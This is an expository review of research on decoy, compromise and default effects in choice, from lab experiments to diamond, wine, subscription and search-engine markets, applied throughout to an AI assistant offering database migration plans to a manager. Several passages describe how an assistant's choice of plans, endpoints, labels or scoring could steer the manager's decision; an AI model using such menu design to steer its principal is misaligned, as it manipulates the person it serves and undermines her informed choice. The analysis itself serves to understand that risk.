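Huber, Payne and Puto replied with *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014), in the same volume of the *Journal of Marketing Research*. They argued that a decoy matters when people have only weak preferences between the target and the competitor, either because the products are unfamiliar or because they like both about equally. They added that people must easily see that the target beats the decoy, and must not find the decoy so appealing or repellent that they react to it for its own sake. Simonson defended the effect on similar grounds in *Vices and Virtues of Misguided Replications* (2014).

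Some of the failures do look like violations of these conditions. One of the 19 everyday choices was between DVDs of *Speed* and *Grease*, with *Grease 2* as the decoy, and most people who have an opinion of *Grease* will not change it when the sequel is also offered. In a test with paper towels and facial tissues, 21% of people chose the inferior tissues, presumably because they could not tell or did not care which were better.

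The gamble results are harder to explain away. People could see the dominance on the wheels, since they read the odds accurately and avoided the decoy. Their preferences weren't obviously stronger with wheels either. Without the decoy, 14% chose the risky gamble with figures and 24% with wheels, so the split was closer to even in the format where the decoy failed. The same is true of the small-prize gambles and the televisions. An even split doesn't prove that individuals were undecided, because half may have strongly preferred each option. But if the decoy worked mainly where preferences were weak, we would expect the split to be closer to even in the format where it succeeded.

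In *A zero attraction effect in naturalistic choice* (2021), Trendl, Stewart and Mullett tried to meet all the conditions in advance. They used films, and chose decoys that people had rated at least three points lower than both the target and the competitor on a seven-point scale. Only 4.3% of choices went to the decoy, and the attraction effect was zero. In *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava object that this test was unfair, because a film three points worse than both alternatives loses to the competitor as clearly as it loses to the target, and so gives people no special reason to favour the target. This is a good objection to the film study, but it also adds another condition to the list, eleven years after the replies and again in response to a failure to find the effect.

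The replies suggest that the effect is narrower than researchers claimed before 2014, when they described it as robust, wide in scope and a general feature of human choice. The experiments now support an effect on people who don't much mind which option they get, or don't know which they prefer, and who are comparing figures that show one option is plainly better than another. The evidence for this narrower effect is good, and some of the best comes from Frederick and colleagues themselves.

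An AI assistant's questions often fall within those limits. The manager has probably never compared migration plans before and may have no settled view. The assistant lists the days and hours in columns, which make it obvious that the fourteen-day plan is worse than the ten-day one. If it described the plans in words instead, the fourteen-day plan would probably have less effect on her choice, but she would also find the plans harder to compare.

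### What the pull is worth in money

An effect that appears only when people are nearly indifferent may do them little harm, since they would be almost as happy with the other option. To test this, researchers need choices in which one option is better by a known amount. Few decoy experiments have even involved real stakes. Of 52 studies that Lichters and colleagues listed in 2015, only one paid people in a way that gave them a reason to choose carefully.

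Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), in *A monetary measure of the strength and robustness of the attraction effect*, set 202 students in Germany a task with a right answer. The students had to buy enough paint to cover a fixed area and could keep any money they didn't spend. Each of three offers showed the price of a bucket and a circle, square or triangle representing the area it would cover. The best offer had the lowest price per square metre, but the students had to judge that by eye. The decoy had the same shape and size as the target and cost more. Each student did 18 of these tasks, and one, drawn at random, determined the payment.

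The competitor was sometimes a better buy than the target and sometimes a worse one, by up to about €9.50 either way. Crosetto and Gaudeul could therefore fit a curve relating the chance of choosing the target, *p*, to its advantage over the competitor, *m*, as a percentage of earnings. Leaving out the terms that let each student differ from the average, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.164 + 0.020 × *m*.

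When the two offers are equally good, *m* is zero and the right-hand side is 0.164, which corresponds to a 54% chance of choosing the target. Someone unaffected by the decoy would choose it 50% of the time. The chance falls to 50% when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when *m* is −0.164 / 0.020, or about −8%. Crosetto and Gaudeul conclude that students favoured the target until it was about 8% more expensive than the competitor. Excluding choices of the decoy changes the constants to 0.308 and 0.021, which raises the chance at equal value to about 58% and the 8% price difference to 15%.

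"More expensive" is a little misleading, because the 8% is a share of the students' earnings, about 90 cents out of €11.40. The paint cost around €50 (100 square metres at roughly 50 cents each), so the effect was closer to 2% of the price.

The 8% figure also depends on how hard the task was. The slope of 0.020 is very shallow. A target that was 10% better than the competitor had a 59% chance of being chosen, and one that was 10% worse still had a 49% chance. If the students had been twice as good at judging areas, and the slope had been 0.040, the same tilt at equal value would have meant a pull of 4%. It would be wrong to apply the 8% to a choice between plans with clearly printed figures, where people can see a difference of that size without having to judge areas.

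A more basic limit is that every menu in the analysis had a decoy. Crosetto and Gaudeul compare the target's share with 50%, not with its share in a group that saw only the target and the competitor. Suppose a student couldn't judge areas across shapes at all, and assumed that the three offers had independent prices. She can see that one of the two squares is cheaper than the other. The cheaper of two random offers has a two in three chance of being the cheapest of three, so she should choose it over the triangle. Her assumption would be reasonable but false, because the researchers built the decoy to be worse than the target. Part of the 8% could come from such guesses. A principal who can't evaluate an assistant's plans might reason the same way, and would be wrong for the same reason if the assistant had added the losing plan as an afterthought.

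### Which share to count

The 8% and 15% figures differ because only one counts the people who chose the decoy, and the same decision affects whether some published effects exist. Sen (1998), one of the studies that Frederick and colleagues failed to replicate, used verbal descriptions of restaurants and reported that a decoy raised the target's share from 38% to 61%. But the 61% is of 28 people and excludes 18 who chose the decoy. Including them lowers the target's share to 37%, about the same as without the decoy.

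Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed more recent published experiments that used two three-option menus with opposite decoys, to check how much it matters if the menus are pooled before relative shares are calculated. Pooling caused little distortion in the decoy effect, because few people choose a dominated option and the total choices of the other two options therefore stay similar across the menus. In all five articles, pooling led to the same conclusion as calculating the shares separately for each menu.

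Switching from relative to absolute share had more effect. Of four articles that had reported a decoy effect, three still showed one, though it was usually smaller. In the fourth, where participants had to pick the largest of three rectangles, the effect disappeared. The published 95% interval for the target's relative share was 51.4% to 54.8%, but the interval for its absolute share was 48.2% to 52.6%, which includes the 50% expected if regularity holds. The result of an experiment with consumer products such as notebook computers barely changed, with an interval of 58% to 64%.

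The rectangle result may still violate IIA, but the data no longer support a violation of regularity, the finding that made the decoy effect famous. A shift in relative share is enough to cause problems for an assistant trying to learn which of two plans its principal prefers.

### Repulsion effects and lopsided comparisons

Adding a decoy sometimes seems to make people less likely to choose the target. Frederick and colleagues gave people cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a powdered soft drink, and the share choosing grape fell from 53% to 39% when they could also taste a watered-down grape version. One explanation is that a bad product puts people off similar ones, as a mediocre French meal might put someone off French food altogether. Frederick and colleagues suggest that when options aren't presented in abstract tables, this repulsion effect may be more common than the attraction effect.

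Their own results only weakly support that. The drop for grape was not quite significant. Neither was the 18-point drop for televisions with photographs, which did not reappear when they repeated the experiment with about 4,000 web users. In the 27 tests with a non-numeric attribute, they found one significant repulsion effect, about as many as chance would produce.

The strongest evidence for repulsion came from experiments in which Spektor and colleagues arranged rectangles in a triangle on the screen and asked people to pick the largest. But when Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalyzed the first of these experiments, from 2018, using absolute shares, the repulsion effect disappeared there too. Regularity fails in this direction only if the competitor's absolute share averages more than 50% across the two menus, and the average was not that high.

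Rath and colleagues then repeated the rectangle task with 68 students in the final analysis. The target's relative share was 50.0%, so the decoy neither raised nor lowered it. They also reanalysed a later experiment by Spektor and colleagues that used bars and again found no reliable effect in either direction.

They think the problem with rectangles is that the decoy is too obviously worse than both the target and the competitor, because people may judge by area and the decoy is the smallest. A proper decoy should be clearly worse than the target and less clearly worse than the competitor. To make such a decoy, they drew star-like shapes and asked people which one would need the least sand to fill it out into a square. They first showed the shapes in pairs. With stars, people were 18 percentage points more accurate at spotting the decoy when it appeared beside the target than beside the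 competitor. With rectangles, the gap was 8.5 points.

When 42 students saw three stars arranged in a triangle, the target's relative share was 53.7%. This is a small but statistically clear decoy effect, in a layout where earlier researchers had found no effect or a reversed one. Rath and colleagues tested only relative share, so the result is evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Whether it also violates regularity depends on how often students chose the decoy. If they chose it more than about 7% of the time, the target's absolute share was below 50%.

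The evidence that comparisons must be lopsided is still slight, although the idea is appealing and researchers can check for lopsidedness before an experiment by showing people the options in pairs. The star and rectangle experiments differed in the question people answered as well as in the shapes, so they amount to one comparison between two tasks. The rectangles also showed some lopsidedness in pairs but had no effect in threes, which Rath and colleagues attribute to the triangular layout. In a further experiment of theirs, people rated target–decoy pairs as easier to compare than competitor–decoy pairs, especially when the two shapes were side by side, but the difference in accuracy shrank to 2 points and was no longer significant.

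The gambles are also a problem for this account. A 28% chance of $30 is clearly worse than a 28% chance of $33, but whether it is worse than a 73% chance of $12 depends on the person's attitude to risk. This asymmetry is about as strong as it could be, whether people see the odds as a percentage or as a wheel. Yet adding the $30 gamble raised the $33 gamble's share by 16 points when the odds were shown as percentages and by 1 point when they were shown as wheels.

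## Experiments on the middle option

An assistant could delete every database plan on its list that another plan beats outright. That would get rid of decoys, but a manager choosing from the rest might still lean towards the middle plan, because an option can benefit from being in the middle even when there is no decoy.

Simonson showed this with five calculators. The most basic had eight functions and a 1% chance of needing repair within two years. Each step up added eight functions and two percentage points of repair risk, so none of the five dominated another. Each student chose from three neighbouring calculators, and about 120 students saw each menu.

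| Calculator | Menu from 8 to 24 functions | Menu from 16 to 32 functions | Menu from 24 to 40 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 functions, 1% | 5% | – | – |
| 16 functions, 3% | 48% | 26% | – |
| 24 functions, 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 functions, 7% | – | 29% | 40% |
| 40 functions, 9% | – | – | 24% |

The 16-function calculator had a 48% share when it was the middle option and 26% when it was the most basic. Position doesn't explain all of that drop, because hardly anyone chose the 8-function calculator, while 29% chose the 32-function one that replaced it, leaving fewer people to choose the other two. A fairer comparison includes only the 16-function and 24-function calculators, which were on both menus. The 16-function calculator's share of that pair fell from 51% to 37%. With fixed tastes it should have risen, because the 32-function calculator is closer to the 24-function one and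 should have drawn more people away from it. Simonson and Tversky found the same pattern with portable grills that differed in cooking area and weight.

These results violate IIA but not regularity, since the middle-position shares of the 16-function and 24-function calculators add up to only 93%. More than half of the comparisons behind Simonson's average gain of 17.5 points for middle options are also between two three-option menus. That average is therefore a poor guide to how much an option gains when someone adds an extreme alternative to an existing pair.

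Simonson also ran a cleaner test in which the extreme option was unavailable, like the out-of-stock calculator battery. Students chose between an apartment 11 miles away with a condition rating of 90 and one 6 miles away rated 75. Half chose the nearer one. When the list also described an unavailable apartment 1 mile away rated 60, the share rose to 66%. If the groups were alike, the unavailable apartment changed the choice of at least 16 students in 100.

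### Adding a dearer camera

Simonson and Tversky tested what happens when the extreme option can actually be bought. They gave students pictures and catalogue descriptions of Minolta cameras. One group of 106 saw two models, and another group of 115 saw those two and the top model in the range.

| Camera | Price | Share of two | Share of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
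| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | – | 21% |

Among people who chose either the $240 camera or the cheapest one, the share choosing the $240 camera rose from 50% to 72%. Its share of all choices rose by only 7 points, with a 95% interval of about −6 to +20 points for groups of this size. The experiment is therefore good evidence against IIA but weak evidence against regularity.

A small change in absolute share can hide a lot of switching. Suppose the two groups were alike and nobody moved from the $240 camera to the cheapest. If half the people who chose the $470 camera would otherwise have chosen the $240 one, the $240 camera lost 10 or 11 buyers for every 100 people and must have gained 17 or 18 from the cheapest. That gain would be 7 if all the $470 camera's buyers came from the cheapest camera, and 28 if they all came from the $240 one.

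A middle option can also be less popular than one of the extremes. Simonson and Tversky asked about 40 students per menu to choose binoculars. When the menu had only a 7× pair for $20 and a 17× pair for $44, 45% chose the 7× pair and 55% the 17× pair. They then added a 12× pair for $32, halfway between the others in power and price. It took 28% of choices, all at the expense of the 7× pair, whose share fell to 17%. When the 12× pair cost $36 instead, only 24% chose it, and the 17× pair's share rose to 71%. The groups were small, but choices among the cassette players shifted towards quality in a similar way.

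### Choosing in front of an audience

Expecting to justify a choice to classmates strengthened the compromise effect in Simonson's pilot but made little difference in his main study. He suggests that many students in the main study did not take the warning about justifying their choices seriously. The instructions changed students' expectations less at two of the three universities than at the third, his own, where they significantly strengthened the compromise effect. His explanation is plausible, but he arrived at it after seeing the results.

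A follow-up study suggests that choosing the middle option helps people avoid criticism when others are watching. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a class would judge each choice. They expected less criticism of an option when it was in the middle, but they did not think it would be easier to justify. When he asked about habits, 65 said they would be more likely to criticise someone who tends to avoid middle options. Others thought that people who always choose the middle were "wishy washy" or settling for mediocrity.

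Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the effect. Simonson had 21 graduate students think aloud as they chose. When they chose the middle option, 71% of their transcripts were longer than the median, compared with 32% when they chose something else. They were also more likely to call the decision difficult and to weigh both sides. This suggests that people often take the middle option after trying and failing to settle the trade-off. If so, an assistant should not treat a manager's long, careful reply as evidence that the manager would have given the same answer on another menu.

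### How large the effect is across studies

Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha (2016), in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion*, pooled 142 experimental observations and found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others. They call the effect robust, but its strength varied by up to three times the average depending on the experiment's design.

| Makes the effect weaker or less likely | Makes the effect stronger or more likely |
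|---|---|
| A trade-off between price and quality | More attributes to trade off |
| Products that people use up quickly | Practical products |
| Comparing a pair with a menu of three | Attributes described without numbers |
| | Adding the new option at the high-quality end |

Describing plans in words may therefore make the middle option more attractive, even though it would probably weaken a decoy. A database migration also has several of the features in the right-hand column, since it is a practical purchase and usually involves more than two attributes.

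An earlier analysis by the same researchers shows how much the choice of measure matters. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, took 83 cases from 13 studies and calculated two effects for each. Both compare the odds of choosing an option when it is in the middle with the odds when it is not, on a logarithmic scale. For the cameras, the two effects are

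absolute: ln(57/43) − ln(50/50) = 0.28

relative: ln(57/22) − ln(50/50) = 0.95.

For the same choices, the compromise effect is more than three times as large on one measure as on the other. After Neumann and colleagues adjusted for differences in design, both measures showed an average gain for the middle option across the 83 cases. Gains in absolute share were more likely when the comparison was between two three-option menus than when a third option was added to a pair. Neumann and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect depended on how far the extreme options were from the middle one, so moving the extremes closer together may not weaken it.

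Some researchers use a third measure, the proportion of people who take the middle option on a single menu. UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground* describes research by Aimee Drolet and Reid Hastie in which nearly 200 people chose baseball tickets, ice cream and binoculars. Young adults took the middle option 41% of the time and older participants nearly 61%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Perhaps avoiding extremes becomes a habit with age. But without a second menu, one can't tell whether people chose an option because it was in the middle or because they liked the product itself. The 2016 meta-analysis found that the three measures can lead to contradictory conclusions about which design choices matter.

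Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found that, as in the camera study, the decoy and compromise effects were both robust for relative shares and weak for absolute shares. They also note that nearly all the experiments arranged the options' attributes in one very specific way, and that leading models make different predictions for other arrangements. This matters here because an assistant's plans will rarely be spaced as neatly as Simonson's calculators.

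These results mean that adding an extreme option steers people away from the opposite extreme more effectively than it steers them to the middle. Adding the $470 camera raised the $240 camera's share by perhaps 7 points, because the new camera took some buyers itself. The cheapest camera's share fell by 28 points, when it would have fallen by 10 or 11 if the new camera had taken equally from both. Similarly, an assistant that adds a thirty-day plan to a one-day and a ten-day plan may win few extra approvals for ten days, yet greatly reduce the chance that the manager picks one day.

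The weak effect on absolute shares is less reassuring if the assistant always shows three plans, because it then changes a menu by replacing one plan with another. The calculator experiment used such a replacement, and the 16-function model's share fell by 22 points.

### The same portfolio in different places

Savers' answers about investment portfolios followed the same pattern. In one test in *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?*, Benartzi and Thaler (2002) offered portfolios to members of a university's retirement plan. The portfolios ranged from A, with the lowest risk, to D, with the highest. Mitchell and Utkus (2004), in *Lessons from Behavioral Finance*, report how many members preferred C to B on each of three menus.

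| Menu | Position of C | Savers who preferred C to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Riskiest of three | 29% |
| B, C | Riskier of two | 39% |
| B, C, D | Middle | 54% |

Replacing A with D turned a clear majority for B into a small majority for C, although portfolios B and C had not changed. The percentages compare C only with B, so they don't show how many people would have chosen C with D also available.

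Benartzi and Thaler's main surveys suggest why savers' choices were so easy to shift. They showed people the range of retirement income they could expect from their own portfolio, from the average portfolio of everyone in the plan and from the median one, without saying which was which. According to Logue's (2003) digest of the paper, which has the same title, 62% rated the median portfolio best and only 21% their own. At a second employer, Benartzi and Thaler surveyed people who had turned down a consultant's recommended portfolio, and 61% preferred it to the one they had picked. Savers with firm views about risk would be unlikely to answer this way. But position may also have affected the comparison with the average and the median, because those two are usually close together, which leaves a person's own portfolio at one end of the three.

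In a randomised experiment with 605 people, the Center for Advanced Hindsight's *Are our preferences for risk dependent on relative choices?* found that savers only partly adjust for the range of portfolios they are shown. Each person chose from one of three sets of four portfolios. A portfolio called "Balanced" was the second riskiest in the low-risk set and the safest in the high-risk set. People shown the high-risk set moved towards its safer end, but still chose riskier portfolios than their group would have if the set made no difference, and people shown the low-risk set chose safer ones than their group would have. The portfolios' names may have contributed, since people who think of themselves as balanced investors might look for that word.

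Pension records contain hints of the same effect with real money. *Does menu design influence retirement investment choices?* (Lippi, 2014) examined 27 Italian workplace funds with about 1.7 million members, leaving out the choices of people who had accepted the default. Balanced investments attracted 75.8% of members when they were the middle of three options and 71.4% when they were one of two. Low-risk investments attracted 67.0% as the middle of five options but 34.9% on menus of four, where no option was exactly in the middle. With so many members, these differences are statistically very precise, but nobody assigned the menus at random. Each fund serves a particular category of workers, and only two funds offered five options, so the large gap for low-risk investments could easily come from differences between the workers in those two funds and everyone else.

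### How the endpoints decide which plan is moderate

Suppose the manager asks the assistant for a cautious, a moderate and a bold plan. A cautious plan here is one that keeps the records online, even if the work takes longer. The assistant could offer either of these menus:

| Plan | Menu with the thirty-day plan | Menu with the one-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, no time offline | Cautious | – |
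| 10 days, 2 hours offline | Moderate | Cautious |
| 4 days, 5 hours offline | Bold | Moderate |
| 1 day, 8 hours offline | – | Bold |

The four-day plan is bold on one menu, and the assistant makes it moderate on the other just by swapping the thirty-day plan for the one-day plan. No plan dominates another, so deleting dominated plans would change neither menu. Each label also accurately describes its plan's place on the menu.

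Benartzi and Thaler made the same swap when they replaced portfolio A with D. If a hundred managers responded as those savers did, 29 would prefer the four-day plan to the ten-day plan when the menu also included the thirty-day plan, and 54 would when it included the one-day plan instead. Nobody has shown that managers choosing database plans respond as strongly, and a manager who knows how much downtime her customers will accept may not respond at all.

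Suppose an assistant can choose from twelve plans, ordered from fastest to slowest, and none dominates another. It can make any plan except the fastest and the slowest look moderate by offering it with one faster plan and one slower one. The fourth-fastest plan, for example, appears on 55 possible menus of three. It is in the middle on 24 of them (three faster plans times eight slower ones), the fastest on 28 and the slowest on 3. Even if the assistant ignores position when it picks the three plans, its selection still determines whether this one looks bold or moderate.

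The endpoints don't have to be attractive, either. Only 5% of students wanted the 8-function calculator, and nobody could rent the apartment a mile away. An assistant might include a reckless plan that it expects the manager to reject, perhaps to show that it has considered everything, and still make the next-boldest plan look reasonable. The label "moderate" could add to this effect because it sounds like a judgement about how much risk the company would be taking, but it only describes the plan's place among the three.

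An option can also look moderate because its ratings on different attributes are equal. In *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice* (Chernev, 2004), 360 students chose among phones, wines and sunscreens that were rated on two attributes using the same scale. The middle option had a 44% share when no option had equal ratings. When an option at the edge had equal ratings, such as 60 and 60, it took between 57% and 60%, and the middle option's share fell to 21%.

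If the assistant converts days and hours offline into scores out of 100, the plan whose two scores match may look like the compromise wherever it is on the menu. Which plan that is depends on the conversion. If finishing in one day scores 100, the ten-day plan scores 69 for speed when zero means thirty days, but 36 when zero means fifteen. The assistant could therefore change which plan looks moderate without changing the menu's endpoints.

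## Market evidence from diamonds, subscriptions and search engines

Shoppers face much longer lists than the participants in most experiments on decoys and middle options, often give those lists little attention, and can leave without buying anything. Sales records can show whether menu effects survive those conditions, but they are weaker evidence of causes. When a jeweller marks down a diamond, it may start to dominate other diamonds in the shop, but it is also cheaper than before, and either change could explain a quick sale. Telling the two apart requires varying the menu at random, which researchers have rarely managed in a real market.

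### Diamonds with and without decoys

Diamonds suit studies of the decoy effect because shoppers can tell whether one dominates another from their prices and the four grades that determine quality: cut, carat weight, colour and clarity. UBC Sauder's *Retailers use ‘decoy effect’ to lure consumers into buying pricier products* (2021) gives the example of a one-carat diamond for $10,000, a 1.05-carat diamond for $9,500 and a half-carat diamond for $3,000. If the first two match on their other grades, the 1.05-carat diamond dominates the one-carat diamond, which is then its decoy. The half-carat diamond is the competitor.

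While shopping for an engagement ring, Chunhua Wu noticed that prices on diamond sites kept changing and that better diamonds sometimes cost less than worse ones. Wu and Cosguner (2020), in *Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, analysed sales at a leading online jeweller. Each diamond is a single item that leaves the site once sold, so they modelled its sale rate, the chance that a diamond still on the site sells in the next short period. They jointly estimated how likely shoppers are to detect that one diamond dominates another and how much faster the better diamond sells once they do. The detection probability was only 11% to 25%, but detection multiplied the better diamond's sale rate by 1.8 to 3.2.

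The average effect is much smaller than those multiples suggest. Treat the detection probability as the share of shoppers who notice, *d*, and call the multiple *b*. Shoppers who don't notice buy at the ordinary rate, so the average sale rate, compared with that of a similar diamond without a decoy, is

(1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × *b* = 1 + *d*(*b* − 1).

According to UBC Sauder, budget-minded shoppers are more likely than buyers of expensive diamonds to discover decoys, but they respond less to them. It therefore makes sense to pair the highest detection rate with the lowest multiple, though only approximately.

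| Diamonds | Shoppers who notice | Sale rate among those who notice | Average sale rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | 25% | 1.8 times | 1.20 times |
| More expensive | 11% | 3.2 times | 1.24 times |

Noticing the decoy raises the sale rate of an expensive diamond by 220%, but eight or nine in ten shoppers don't notice it, so the average rise is 24%. Wu and Cosguner estimate that the decoy effect increases the retailer's gross profit by 14.3%. That estimate depends on their model, because nobody observed the same site without its decoys.

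The split between noticing and responding also depends on the model, because sales records don't show what shoppers noticed. An average rise of 20% could mean that a quarter of shoppers noticed and bought 1.8 times as fast, that a tenth noticed and bought three times as fast, or that everyone noticed and bought 1.2 times as fast.

A bigger worry is that a diamond dominating others tends to be a bargain, so shoppers might choose it even without a decoy. A model can adjust for price and quality, but if it slightly underestimates what shoppers will pay for an extra 0.05 carats, the estimated decoy effect will include some ordinary bargain-hunting. The cleanest test would randomly add and remove the one-carat diamond while keeping the 1.05-carat diamond at $9,500.

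Supermarket records point to a much smaller effect. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They picked pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other rated higher on the wine app Vivino, and looked at how shoppers chose between them when the rest of the selection changed. Dominated wines shifted preferences by roughly 1%, and frequent wine buyers were less sensitive to them.

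Devine and colleagues had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred each menu from the wines that customers bought in the same shop on the same day. They checked whether a wine dominated the average of the others, which it can do without dominating any actual bottle. For example, a £10 wine rated 4.0 does not dominate a £15 wine rated 4.2 or a £6 wine rated 3.4, but it is cheaper and higher rated than their average, which is £10.50 and 3.8. Some of the menus they counted as having decoys may therefore have had none, which would make the measured effect too small. The effect may also have been small because shoppers did not notice the decoys, since a wine's price is easier to see in an aisle than its rating on an app.

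### Cutting a long list to three

If shoppers miss most decoys because the list is long, an assistant that shortens the list may make decoys much easier to see. Twelve database plans make 66 pairs, which few managers would check in full, while three plans make only three. If detection rose from 11% to 90% and the multiple stayed at 3.2, the formula's average sale rate would rise from 1.24 to almost 3 times the ordinary rate.

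The real increase would be smaller. People who spot a dominated diamond among thousands are probably comparing carefully and close to buying, so they may respond to it more strongly than other people would. Also, a sale rate can triple, but a share of choices can't exceed 100%, so if half of all managers would pick the ten-day plan anyway, its share can at most double.

Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2021), in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, tested decoy recommendations on a flight-comparison site. A typical search returned about 38 itineraries, and a panel above them recommended the cheapest and the fastest. In one version of the site, the panel also recommended a decoy from the list. A decoy for the fastest flight cost at least as much and took at least as long as that flight, but was still quicker than the cheapest one. When the list contained decoys for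 both recommended flights, the site chose at random which one to show.

The decoy made no detectable difference across 146,851 searches by about 44,000 users. In both versions, about 17% of users clicked through to a seller at least once, and about 5% did so for one of the two original recommendations. Among searches that offered decoys of both kinds, the target and the competitor were each chosen by about 2% of users. The researchers split the searches by length of list, price, device and other features. The one positive result, for trips more than four weeks away, is no more than chance would produce in that many tests.

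These results rule out a large effect but not a modest one. With that number of users, they are compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.4 percentage points between target and competitor, which is a fifth of 2% and about as big as the average effect in the diamond market. The dominance was also less clear than for diamonds, because it covered only price and duration. A traveller might prefer the "dominated" flight for its airline or departure time.

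The site also left the long list in place. Users could scroll past the panel or go to another site, and the decoy was somewhere on the list in both versions. An assistant that shows three plans and omits the other nine changes the menu far more. The manager would be much like a participant in a laboratory experiment, except that her choice has consequences.

The effect of a decoy may also depend on whether people think someone selected the options for them. Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt (2023), in *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with a film-recommendation site. Participants rated at least 20 films and then saw five recommendations, with a note at the top explaining whether these were based on their own ratings or on films' general ratings. With general recommendations, adding a decoy increased demand for the target, as in most earlier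 experiments. With personalised ones, it reduced demand for the target, and more people chose nothing.

Their explanation is that a poor suggestion makes people doubt a system that is supposed to know their tastes. People don't expect a general list to suit them, so a weak film on it doesn't raise the same doubt. An earlier version of the research, *Personalization and the Decoy Effect* (Mousavi, Bockstedt and Adamopoulos, 2021), also reported the negative result for personalised lists. The positive result for general lists is less secure, because the earlier version reported only that the decoy did no harm there. The decoy also didn't help on the flight site, where everyone who made a given search saw the same recommendations.

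The manager would probably expect the assistant's three plans to fit her company, which makes them more like the personalised films. If so, the fourteen-day plan could make her wonder how carefully the assistant had looked and put her off the ten-day plan. The diamond results suggest instead that noticing the bad fourteen-day plan would make the ten-day plan more attractive. Either could happen, depending on whether she compares the plans with each other or uses them to judge the assistant.

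### An extra subscription tier

Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, studied pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site on which fans pay artists a monthly subscription. Many artists offer a tier that costs more than another and gives nothing extra. For example, an artist might offer a basic reward for 300 yen a month, a better one for 500 yen, and the same better reward for 1,000 yen. The 1,000-yen tier is structured like a decoy, but fans subscribe partly to support the artist, so paying double for the same reward can be a sensible way to give more.

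In sales records, new subscribers' odds of choosing the more expensive of two ordinary tiers were 1.7 times as high when the artist had added a decoy tier. Three months earlier, when none of the artists had a decoy, there was no significant difference between those who later added one and those who didn't. This suggests that the decoys steered subscribers toward the more expensive tier, but the artists chose whether to add one, and those who did may have been promoting their work in other ways at the same time.

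Kato and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 8,578 artists with two ordinary tiers, emailing 7,584 of them, chosen at random, to encourage them to add a decoy. Only 4.4% did so, compared with 0.9% of those who got no email. When take-up is this low, researchers estimate the effect of a decoy by dividing the difference in results between the two groups by the difference in take-up. Here the difference in take-up is 0.035, so any difference in results is multiplied by about 29. The method assumes that the email affected sales only by leading some artists to add a decoy.

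The estimated effect on sales was not quite significant for all artists together (*p* = 0.054), but it was for those in the middle half by earlier sales (*p* = 0.005). The researchers describe the second result as a 5.7% rise. However, the estimate is 5.75 on the natural logarithm of sales, which would mean that a decoy multiplied an artist's sales by about 314 (e^5.75). The estimate for all artists is 5.43. Multiplying it by 0.035 gives a gap of 0.19 in log sales between the emailed artists and the rest, so the emailed artists sold about 21% more, although 95.6% of them had added nothing.

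A few extra tiers are very unlikely to have produced that gap. The comparison group in the analysis had only 467 artists, so chance may explain much of it. The emails may also have prompted some artists to update their pages. The pattern doesn't look much like a decoy effect, which should move fans from the 300-yen tier to the 500-yen tier and so raise spending per fan, but the estimated gain came from having more fans. Spending per fan on the two original tiers rose significantly only among the middle half of artists, and that result was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The experiment is therefore weak evidence, despite the random assignment.

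### Choosing, switching and trying a search engine

The evidence on defaults is much stronger. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026, results first released in January 2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues set out to measure how much of Google's lead over Microsoft's Bing comes from people preferring it and how much from its being the default in the Chrome browser. They recruited American desktop users in spring 2024 and recorded their searches through a browser extension. About 96% of the 1,461 people in the final sample normally used Google.

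Their model separates the possible reasons. The share of people who use the search engine that is *not* their browser's default is

*s* = (1 − *φ*) × *S*(*q* − *σ*(1 − *δ*)).

Here *φ* is the share of people who never think about the setting, and *q* is how much better people believe the alternative is (negative if they think it is worse). *σ* is the one-off cost of switching, and multiplying it by 1 − *δ* spreads it over all the later fortnights of use. *S* is the share of people whose personal liking for the default is less than the amount in brackets.

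The experiment randomly assigned people to groups and changed different parts of this formula for each. One group of Google users had to choose a default search engine and then got step-by-step help in setting it. This removed inattention and switching costs but left beliefs about quality unchanged. A second group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, after which nobody reminded them to change it back. A third group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a default without any payment. This also removed inattention and switching costs, but only after people had had a chance to learn what Bing is like.

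| Google users' treatment | Bing's share of searches at first | Bing's share in later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Offered $10 to switch the default for two days | 73% | 40% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose | 60% | 22% |

Having to choose a search engine made almost no difference to Google users, so most of them were not sticking with Google simply because they had never considered which one to use. Among people who started with Bing, having to choose raised Google's share of searches from about 4% to 18%. That group had only 32 people, but the contrast makes sense if many Bing users had kept the default in Microsoft's Edge browser without preferring it.

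Many people's preferences were weak enough for small payments to change their choice. Offering $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%. Offering $10 raised it to 64%, but $25 raised it only to 74%, so some people strongly preferred Google. Participants came from a paid survey panel and may have been unusually willing to change their habits for small sums. They were also younger and better educated than the average American adult.

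### Inattention and learning about quality

The effect of trying Bing can be measured by comparing people who had to choose a search engine straight away with people who had to choose after a trial of Bing that they were offered money to take. By the end of the experiment, Bing's share was 2.5% in the first group and 22% in the second, even though the second group includes everyone who turned the money down. Both groups had made an active choice, so the gap of nearly 20 points comes from trying Bing and not from a forgotten setting.

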